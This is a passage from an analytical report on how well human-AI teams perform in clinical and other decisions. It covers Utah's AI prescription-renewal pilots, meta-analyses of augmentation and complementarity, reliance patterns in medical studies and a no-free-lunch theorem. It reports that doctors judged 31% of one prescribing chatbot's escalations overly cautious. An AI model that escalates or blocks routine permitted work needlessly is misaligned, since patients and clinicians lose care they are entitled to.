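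The first stage compares the AI alone with unaided humans, who are mostly medical students and junior doctors. Exams are also a weaker test for AI than for people. A person who passes has usually spent years with patients, so examiners can assume many ordinary abilities, such as noticing that a patient hasn't understood a question. By 2023, language models could already answer questions of this type well enough to pass comfortably, so the exam would exclude few current systems. Most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised stage. That part of the proposal is consistent with the case for testing the system in use, because it ties the licence to a setting and Bergman says that clinical risk arises at "the deployment layer".

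The standard for adequate performance in that stage is less clear. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. If patients there wait weeks for an appointment, an AI somewhat worse than a doctor might still improve their care. The same AI could make care worse in a city clinic with doctors available. Comparing the AI with the care patients now receive could reveal this difference, which can't be seen by comparing it with an exam median.

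### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to test autonomous care without waiting for a federal licence. In January 2026, the state waived some of its rules to let the company Doctronic use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). The chatbot asks patients about their health and medicines, checks for problems such as drug interactions, and recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but it can't change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

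The pilot is not yet autonomous in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that seven months after the pilot began, it was still in its first phase, in which doctors review the AI's decisions. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information in the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. Doctors also thought 31% of the AI's clinical escalations were overly cautious.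 Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would change the balance between needless escalations and unsafe renewals, and the existing results would no longer describe the system in use.

These figures compare the AI's recommendation with the opinion of a doctor who works for the company and reviews the information the AI collected. They don't show how often doctors renewing prescriptions in the usual way make mistakes, so they can't establish that the AI is at least as good as they are. A fairer test would have independent doctors decide the same requests without seeing the AI's answer, and have a third party judge both sets of decisions against the patients' full records.

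About three months into the first phase, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so this record of a human-AI team provides little evidence about what will happen once most renewals go straight to the pharmacy. The number of reviewed cases also limits the conclusions that can be drawn. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, while Medical Economics (2026) reports a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true serious-error rate of up to about 12 per 1,000.

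The Utah Medical Board (2026) objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill because doses may need adjusting and side effects or new interactions may have appeared. This describes well what a renewal should involve, but the human baseline depends on how consistently busy clinics actually do it, which is an empirical question.

In October 2026, Utah added three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's acne pilot has three stages of physician review. The acne pilot needs a more demanding comparison than the refill pilot because the AI must get both the diagnosis and the drug right, whereas for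 a refill a clinician has already decided both. If reviewers see only the information that the AI gathered, they may agree with the AI and still miss something that a doctor examining the patient would have noticed.

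## Beating the unaided human and beating the better of the two

A trial of the team also needs a standard for the team to beat, and researchers use two. If an error rate is the share of cases in which the decision is wrong, the standards are:

*Augmentation: team's error rate < human's error rate*

*Complementarity: team's error rate < the lower of the human's and the AI's error rates*

Suppose a doctor alone makes 20 errors in 100 cases, an AI alone makes 10, and the doctor with the AI makes 14. This team achieves augmentation, because the doctor makes six fewer errors with the AI than without it. It does not achieve complementarity, because the AI alone makes four fewer errors than the team. If the AI alone made 30 errors instead, the same team would achieve both. The two standards differ only when the AI alone is better than the human alone, as in the Twilt study, where the AI improved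 the readers' ranking of patients but not to the level of the AI alone.

### What 106 experiments found

For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. Those 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results, since many experiments tested several conditions. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

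The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and ratings of quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g ≈ (team's average score − baseline's average score) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary, and the full formula includes a correction for small samples. If people average 70% accuracy alone and 76.4% with the AI, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, then *g* is 0.64. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a gain of 3.2 points would give the same *g*. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But *g* does not measure how many errors the AI prevents, so a "large" effect can mean that only a small number of patients benefit.

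On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) breaks these averages down.

| Results included | Number of results | Team against human alone | Team against the better party |
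|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better than human | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human better than AI | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Deciding tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

The two figures for "human better than AI" describe the same comparison, since the human is the baseline in both. They differ slightly because each comes from a separate statistical model.

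The meta-analysis found that teams were ahead of the AI alone by 0.30 across all the experiments, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Teams did worse when compared with whichever was better in each experiment, the AI or sometimes the human. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) was therefore not quite accurate in summarising the main result as teams failing to surpass AI systems working on their own. On this evidence, an organisation that gave every task to the AI would not have done better than one that used teams throughout, because doing better would have required knowing which tasks to give to the AI.

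The preprint called augmentation "weak synergy" and complementarity "strong synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected to the term "weak synergy". The referee wrote that a stronger AI may merely improve a weaker person's performance, as Google or Word also does, while gaining nothing from the person. Vaccaro and colleagues then adopted the term "augmentation".

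### Who is stronger and what the task is

The difference between +0.46 and −0.54 is the most striking result in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. Two of those tasks appear in the first rows below. The last row comes from a different experiment, in which people edited AI-written summaries.

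| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Summarising posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

With hotel reviews, the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but they still did worse than the AI alone. With birds, it improved their accuracy by only 9 points, but they easily beat the AI alone. In the bird task, people must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, because simply averaging their own views with the AI's would have put the team's accuracy between 73% and 81%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

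Augmentation can therefore increase while complementarity becomes less likely. A manufacturer who recruits weaker readers for a trial will probably show a larger gain over the unaided human while making the team less likely to beat the AI. A large augmentation effect may thus be a sign that the AI is much better than its users.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found a statistically significant difference between deciding tasks, in which participants chose between options or gave a number, and creating tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. But the average for creating tasks was not significantly above zero (interval −0.09 to 0.48), so the evidence that people and AI create better together is weak. The summaries are a counterexample. The task was creative and the humans were better than the AI, yet editing the AI's drafts produced worse summaries than writing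 from scratch.

Results also varied across decision tasks. Teams did much worse than the better of the human or AI alone on yes-or-no decisions (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81), but not when they chose from several categories (+0.11, not significantly different from zero). Many decisions in this field, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram or release a defendant, have two options. The overall average may therefore be too optimistic for them, although most participants in these experiments were not doctors or judges.

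### Clinical studies

The pattern is similar in medicine. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as in the Twilt study. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that the augmentation effect was larger where the AI was stronger than the human.

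Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians who looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time benefited more than clinicians who made an initial judgement before seeing the output. This matches the contrast between the two prostate studies described earlier, though here too the AI systems and readers differed from study to study.

Simultaneous working can have a larger average benefit without being safer in every case. Earlier experiments found that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. If simultaneous working helps mainly by making clinicians follow the AI more, it will help most where the AI is much better than they are and could do harm where the AI is not much better.

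### An experiment in which the teams won

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of complementarity. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid to store the surplus if they ordered too much. In some games, deliveries arrived late or never. A standard formula recommended an order in each round, and in some conditions a language model also gave its own recommendation with reasons. Each participant was to play three games, one in each condition that involved a person.

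The score is profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

| Who places the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.38 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.47 |
| Language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.48 |
| Person who sees both recommendations | 0.53 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.46 |

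People who saw both recommendations scored about 10% more than the better single party, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The "human alone" in this comparison already had the formula's help. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because stock managers commonly work that way, so the experiment is a fair test of adding a language model to current practice. It doesn't show how the team compares with a completely unaided person, because nobody played without advice. Participants played voluntarily in a classroom, with no effect on their grades.

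An average gain of this kind can arise even if no one works well with the AI. Suppose half the players would score 40 alone, half would score 60, and the AI scores 50. The weaker players copy the AI and score 50, while the stronger ones ignore it and score 60. The team average is 55, which beats both the human average of 50 and the AI's 50, but no player beats both their own unaided score and the AI's. The shop owner still benefits, but the gain comes from the right players following the AI rather than from joint judgement.

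To find out whether this had happened, Baek and colleagues needed to know how many people scored higher with the language model than they or the model would have scored alone. Nobody played the same game twice, so they couldn't observe this directly, but they could calculate a minimum. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less even if each got the better of their own solo score and the model's. If only 40% score that low when working with the model, at least 40% must have beaten both solo scores. The minimum was 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games.

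These minimums are probably too high. Each is based on the largest gap between two distributions, with only about 20 players in each group, and chance alone would usually produce some gap. The average individual gain was clearly positive in only one of the three games, and the estimate was slightly below zero in another. Some players probably did better with the AI than either would have done alone, while others would have done better to follow the AI or ignore it. The evidence for complementarity on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that most individuals achieved it.

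### Problems with the average

Researchers usually identify the "better party" from the same results they use to judge the team, which gives that party an advantage. Suppose a human, an AI and a team are all right 80% of the time in the long run, and a researcher tests each on 100 cases. Each score will typically land about 4 points above or below 80%. If the human's and the AI's errors are independent, the higher of their two scores will average about 82%, so the team will look about 2 points worse than the better party on average. The bias is largest when the human and the AI are close in accuracy and the test is small. It probably makes the estimate of −0.23 somewhat too negative, but it can't easily explain the much larger shortfall where the AI was better. A researcher can avoid the bias by identifying the better party on one set of cases and comparing it with the team on another.

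Another concern is that 164 of the 370 results came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Teams with crowdworkers fell further below the better party than other teams did (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not significant. The other teams also included students, so this comparison is weak evidence about experienced professionals.

Participants also had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies told participants the correct answers. Teams tended to beat the better of the two when participants received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers (*g* = 0.30, though the interval included zero), but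 fell short when participants received explanations without the answers (*g* = −0.31). No study randomly assigned whether participants received the answers, so other differences between the studies might explain this. The inventory game fits the pattern, because players saw the actual demand after every order.

Most of the experiments also predate today's leading language models, and many used simple classifiers, according to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The breakdown in the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that this matters. Teams using simpler models did much worse than the better party (−0.59), while teams using deep learning did about as well (−0.02). The estimate also rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023, although the 2023 figure is not significantly different from zero. Better AI might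 make better teams, but researchers may also have chosen different tasks in later years.

Progress in AI can also make it harder for teams to beat the better of the two. AI systems now outperform people on many more tasks, and teams tended to do worse than the AI alone on such tasks. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

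Even for the period it covers, the average is a poor prediction for any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread they estimate, roughly four in ten are above zero. A hospital therefore can't infer from −0.23 that its own radiologists make the AI worse. The true average gain for augmentation may be smaller than 0.64, because statistical tests suggested that studies showing a gain over the unaided human were more likely to be published.

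A referee for Nature Human Behaviour argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious errors, a benefit that average performance does not capture. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 50 errors, five of them dangerous, and a team makes 60, one of them dangerous. If a dangerous error counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the team does better despite making more errors, with a weighted total of 69 against the AI's 95. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are. Such measures require far more cases than most of these experiments had, because a test with 30 cases will almost never contain an error that occurs once in 1,000.

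### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues object more basically that complementarity should not be the sole standard for judging a human-AI team. Researchers can calculate it only after they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI's advice on a current patient. That patient needs to know whether to believe the diagnosis. To address this question, Ferrario and colleagues draw on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives correct results. They treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that the team is such a process, along with evidence such as training, monitoring and validation in the conditions of use. They describe its role as "evidential rather than constitutive".

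Complementarity can't be necessary for reliability, because a perfect AI would rule it out. No team could make fewer errors than an AI that makes none, so a doctor who always followed that AI would never achieve complementarity, even though patients could rely on the diagnoses.

This argument shows that complementarity should not be the sole standard, but it leaves unclear how much evidence complementarity provides. If a hospital already knows that a team errs in 2% of cases, learning that each party alone errs in 4% does not lower the team's error rate, but it does help explain why the team is reliable. A team that beats its AI must be correcting some of the AI's errors, while a team that only matches it may be approving everything. That difference could matter if a software update makes the AI worse.

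Complementarity would give perverse results as a pass mark. A regulator who required it would reject a team with an error rate of 1.1% because the AI alone had 1.0%, but accept a team with an error rate of 25% because its members alone had 28% and 30%. It also ignores the extra work a team may need. A team that beats the AI by a tenth of a percentage point passes even if it takes twice as long on each case, which in a busy clinic leaves less time for other patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore urge researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", in which the gain does not depend on putting a disproportionate burden on the people in the team.

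## How disagreements between human and AI are settled

A team's average score shows whether it beat the AI, but not where it gained or lost. That requires knowing, for each case, whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) write these as three digits, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which gives eight "reliance patterns". In a case marked 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the seven medical studies they analysed.

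| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Person wrongly rejected the AI's answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | Person rightly rejected the AI's answer | 202 | 954 |
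| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Total | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans each would make 1,440 readings, but the published counts add up to 1,548. The percentages below use the published counts.

Campagner and colleagues link each pattern to a psychological bias, such as automation bias for 100. But the digits record only what happened, so a radiologist whose pattern is 010 may distrust machines or may have had a sensible reason that turned out to be wrong.

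### Right and wrong overrides

The team is right when the last digit is 1, and the AI is right when the middle digit is 1:

*Team accuracy = P(001) + P(011) + P(101) + P(111)*

*AI accuracy = P(010) + P(011) + P(110) + P(111)*

Two terms appear in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

*Team − AI = [P(101) + P(001)] − [P(010) + P(110)]*

For yes-or-no questions, the first bracket contains every override that was right and the second contains every override that was wrong. The team therefore beats the AI only if more than half of its overrides are right. The same subtraction for the human alone, who is right when the first digit is 1, gives:

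*Team − human = [P(011) + P(001)] − [P(100) + P(110)]*

Here the brackets contain changes of mind for the better and for the worse.

The knee data come from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then confirmed or changed their own. Accuracy was 76.3% for the radiologists alone, 80.2% for the AI alone and 77.3% for the team. The radiologists overrode the AI correctly 203 times and wrongly 249 times, so the team had 46 fewer correct readings than the AI, a gap of 3.0 percentage points. They changed a wrong first diagnosis to a right one 47 times and a right one to a wrong one 32 times, which put the team 1.0 point above the unaided radiologists.

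The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 507 readings. If the radiologists had sided with the right party every time, and had kept the answers on which both agreed, they would have been right in 94.6% of readings. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses this kind of ceiling as the benchmark for complementarity, so a team has to beat whichever party did better on each individual case. Ferrario proves that a team that only chooses between the two answers can at best tie with this benchmark. The ceiling shows how much better a team could have done by choosing correctly, but it is too strict as a pass mark, because even a team that settled every disagreement correctly would fail.

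### A team that beat both

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to judge from videos whether each of 504 growths in the bowel was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. When the endoscopists used a commercial AI system, they overrode it correctly 1,199 times and incorrectly 424 times, so the team scored 7.3 points above the AI alone. They changed their own answers for the better in 1,072 readings and for the worse in 713, so the team also scored 3.4 points above the endoscopists alone.

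One reason may be that the endoscopists could tell when the AI was unsure. It showed its diagnosis live on the video, and the diagnosis could change or disappear from moment to moment. When endoscopists first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if its confidence seemed very low. These impressions were informative, since the AI was right 91% of the time in the first group and 67% in the second.

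The team's lead over the AI is less secure than its lead over the unaided endoscopists. The AI's score of 72.9% counts an output as an error whenever the endoscopist found it uncertain or failed to notice it, which happened in 14% of readings. The endoscopists' own "uncertain" answers also counted as errors, but made up only about 2% of their answers. An AI working alone would need a default for unclear cases, and tossing a coin would raise its accuracy to about 80.0%, against 80.2% for the team. When Reverberi and colleagues had software interpret the AI's display, still treating "uncertain" as wrong, the AI scored 79.3%. On either figure, the AI was better than the unaided endoscopists and only slightly worse than the team.

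The "first judgement" in this study also came from a separate session at least two weeks earlier, in which the AI had already drawn a box around the growth, so even the human alone had some help. Some changes of mind may have happened only because people are inconsistent when they judge the same video twice. This could be why the final decision went against both the first judgement and the AI in 4% of readings, compared with under 1% in the knee study.

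### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of when to override a formula is much older than modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions based on clinicians' judgement with predictions calculated from data by a formula. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making this comparison a central question in applied psychology. The few studies available in 1954 favoured the formula, and later ones did too. In his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

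Meehl nevertheless described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction, because the formula has no information about the leg, even if it is very accurate on ordinary evenings.

The example also shows how strong the reason for an override has to be. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly conclusive. A doctor's feeling that a patient doesn't look ill is much weaker evidence, and a doctor who overrides the formula on every such feeling will do worse than the formula. In the knee study, the radiologist was right and the AI wrong in 223 readings, about one in seven. The radiologists kept the right answer in 202 of these, but they also kept their own wrong answer in 238 readings in which the AI was right.

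Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" for any case in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. This is broader than Meehl's example, because it includes lucky guesses and cases where both had the same information.

### Conditions for complementarity

Campagner and colleagues state three conditions:

- **Human correction:** P(101) > P(010). When the person and the AI disagree and the final decision follows the person, the person is usually right.
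- **Algorithmic correction:** P(011) > P(100). When the final decision follows the AI instead, the AI is usually right.
- **Agreement:** P(001) = P(110) = 0. When the person and the AI give the same answer, the final decision is that answer.

Agreement removes two terms from each identity. The team's lead over the AI becomes P(101) − P(010), and its lead over the human becomes P(011) − P(100). Human correction then holds exactly when the team beats the AI, and algorithmic correction holds exactly when the team beats the human. This gives their Theorem 1, that under agreement a team achieves complementarity if and only if both kinds of correction hold.

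If one party is known to be more accurate, only one kind of correction needs checking. When the AI is more accurate and agreement holds, checking human correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI must also beat the less accurate human. When the human is more accurate, checking algorithmic correction is enough.

Theorem 2 replaces agreement with a looser condition, that final decisions against both parties are right at least as often as they are wrong. Both kinds of correction then still guarantee complementarity, but a team can achieve complementarity without meeting all these conditions. Theorem 4 gives the exact requirement for any team:

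*P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)*

*P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)*

These are the two identities rearranged, so data can't confirm or refute them. They help locate a team's losses, but they don't explain why people settled disagreements as they did.

Campagner and colleagues define "appropriate reliance", a common standard, as accepting correct advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. A team can meet this standard and still do worse than its AI. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 120 cases, and the AI is right in 100 of them. The doctor accepts its advice in 60 of those 100 and rejects it in 15 of the other 20. This meets both conditions, but the doctor has corrected 15 of the AI's errors and added 40 new ones. Theorem 3 gives extra conditions under which appropriate reliance leads to complementarity, for example that the doctor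 wrongly accepts advice exactly as often as they wrongly reject it.

### The seven clinical studies

The seven data sets cover knee scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), spinal X-rays and four kinds of endoscopy. The last column gives the share of overrides that were right, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | AI | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Right overrides |
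|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 45% |
| ECG | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the colon | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 48% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 69% |
| Colorectal growths | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 74% |

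Every team beat the unaided clinicians, but only the last three also beat the AI. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies. Human correction failed in the first four, the only four in which the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and argue that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, so its errors remain.

The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four studies where the team fell short, clinicians whose first judgement was right kept it against a wrong AI in 85% to 91% of cases. In the colitis and colorectal studies, where the team succeeded, they did so in only 78% and 64% of cases. The four teams fell short because they made the opposite mistake of using the AI too little. Clinicians who were wrong at first kept their answer against a correct AI in 59% to 84% of cases, compared with 23% in the colorectal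 study and 19% in the X-ray study.

A stronger AI makes complementarity harder because people must be better at telling when to keep their own answers. In the knee study, the AI was right in 284 of the 507 disagreements and the radiologists in 223. Leaving aside the few decisions that went against both, radiologists using the AI could beat it only if they were at least 284 ÷ 223, or 1.27, times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. They kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.08. In the study of bleeding risk, clinicians needed a ratio of 2.1 and managed 1.3. Where people are more accurate than the AI, the required ratio is below 1, so even someone who ignores the AI will beat it. This helps explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did much better, relative to the stronger party, when that party was the human.

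Some of the results are also close. The small-bowel team fell short of the AI by 21 readings out of 4,480. The colitis team beat the unaided clinicians by 70 out of 4,336, and a net 37 of those came from decisions that went against both the clinician's first judgement and the AI. If the question had only two possible answers, the AI didn't help when clinicians corrected a mistake this way, and a second look at the video may have made the difference. The X-ray study has the largest gain but used only 12 images. Its counts add up to 288 readings, although seven surgeons reading 12 images each would make 84.

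Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers prepared. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza and colleagues set its accuracy at 80% for the knee scans and 70% for the ECGs, and made its advice correct on the first five ECGs so as not to put off the people reading them. Researchers who prepare the answers also choose which cases the AI gets wrong, and this affects how easily a doctor can catch its errors. A real system might fail on images that doctors find easy, or on the same ones that confuse them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that seven of them used a simulated AI. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the seven clinical studies are at least stronger in that respect.

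To record a reliance pattern, researchers must ask people for a judgement before showing them the AI's answer, and asking may change how people behave. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), the source of three of the endoscopy data sets, classes this human-first order as "inhibition" because it is meant to discourage mindless reliance on the AI. The order may also make people stick to the answer they have already given. In the knee and ECG experiments, readers who saw the AI's answer from the start were more accurate than both those who answered first and the AI alone. The failures in the table may therefore reflect the order of work as much as the strength of the AI.

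### The no-free-lunch theorem

People settle disagreements badly, but fixed rules can fail too. A hospital could have the doctor and the AI each state a probability of disease, then average the two or follow whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no such rule is safe in general, even if both parties judge their own uncertainty perfectly.

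The theorem assumes that each party is calibrated. Among all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 20% chance of disease, exactly 20% have it. A rule turns the stated probabilities into a yes or a no, always in the same way. Peng and colleagues call a rule "reliable" if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the patients are like. This is a much lower bar than complementarity. The theorem says that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except where another party is completely certain. (It also allows a fixed answer when the chosen party says exactly 50%.)

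An example built in the same way as their proof shows what goes wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 34 patients.

| Patients | Have the disease | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | No | 0% | 60% |
| 12 | No | 20% | 0% |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of illness for the same 20 patients, six of whom are ill. Each says 60% for five patients and 20% for the other 15, and three patients in each group are ill, so both are calibrated. If each says yes above 50%, each makes five errors, two false alarms and three missed cases. Averaging their estimates gives 40% for all six ill patients, so all six are missed. Following the more confident party also misses all six, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is. Both rules do worse than either the doctor or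 the AI alone.

The doctor's 20% estimate is correct across all 15 patients, but the three whom the AI puts at 60% are all ill. Calibration describes each party separately, not what happens when they disagree. Answering yes whenever either party does would produce only four errors here, but by the theorem, that rule would also fail on some other group of patients. The proof takes one pair of estimates where a rule goes against the doctor and another where it goes against the AI, constructs a group of patients for each pair so that the rule is wrong both times, and combines the two groups.

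The exception for certainty resembles Meehl's broken-leg case. One party makes the decisions, and the other steps in only when it is certain. This can't do harm if the second party is always right when it is certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the cases where the two disagree may be the ones where the second party is wrong. Real doctors are sometimes certain but wrong, so they don't fully meet this condition.

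The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone. It does not imply that teams can't beat both parties, or that averaging usually fails. Campagner and colleagues inaccurately describe it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for fixed rules that use only the parties' overall accuracy. The theorem concerns probabilities for individual cases, and it allows a rule to succeed in many settings as long as it fails in some. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions in which all errors count equally. If the score is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers.

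The theorem also doesn't cover a doctor who looks at the scan again after a disagreement, because the final decision then depends on more than two numbers. That doctor may do better than any fixed rule, but isn't guaranteed to. The result means that a regulator with proof that the AI and the doctor are each accurate and well calibrated still lacks proof that the team is accurate.

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra information that can make combining judgements work. The first is a record of how both parties' estimates relate to the truth. In the example, a hospital with such records would learn that patients with one estimate of 60% and one of 20% are always ill, and could classify all 34 correctly. Deferral rules, which send each case to either the human or the AI, depend on such records. The second is knowledge that the parties make their errors independently. Independent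 errors make a majority vote of many jurors more accurate than a single juror, but a hospital can't assume that its radiologists and its AI err independently when they read the same scan.

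## Shared evidence and double counting

A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray share much of their evidence. If both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, since whatever misled one could have misled the other. A radiologist who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts the shadow twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It can make a person with an accurate AI do worse than the AI alone, and sometimes worse than they would have done unaided.

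### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The main evidence from medicine is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital. The radiologists always saw the X-rays, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone, so only the radiologists could use the history.

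The experiment had three designs:

- 159 radiologists read each patient once, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

The second and third designs show how the AI changed one person's judgement of one patient.

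Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgment of five chest specialists as the standard. An abnormality counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. A radiologist's error was the difference between their probability and this answer. For example, a radiologist who gave a 30% probability to an absent abnormality had an error of 0.30. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

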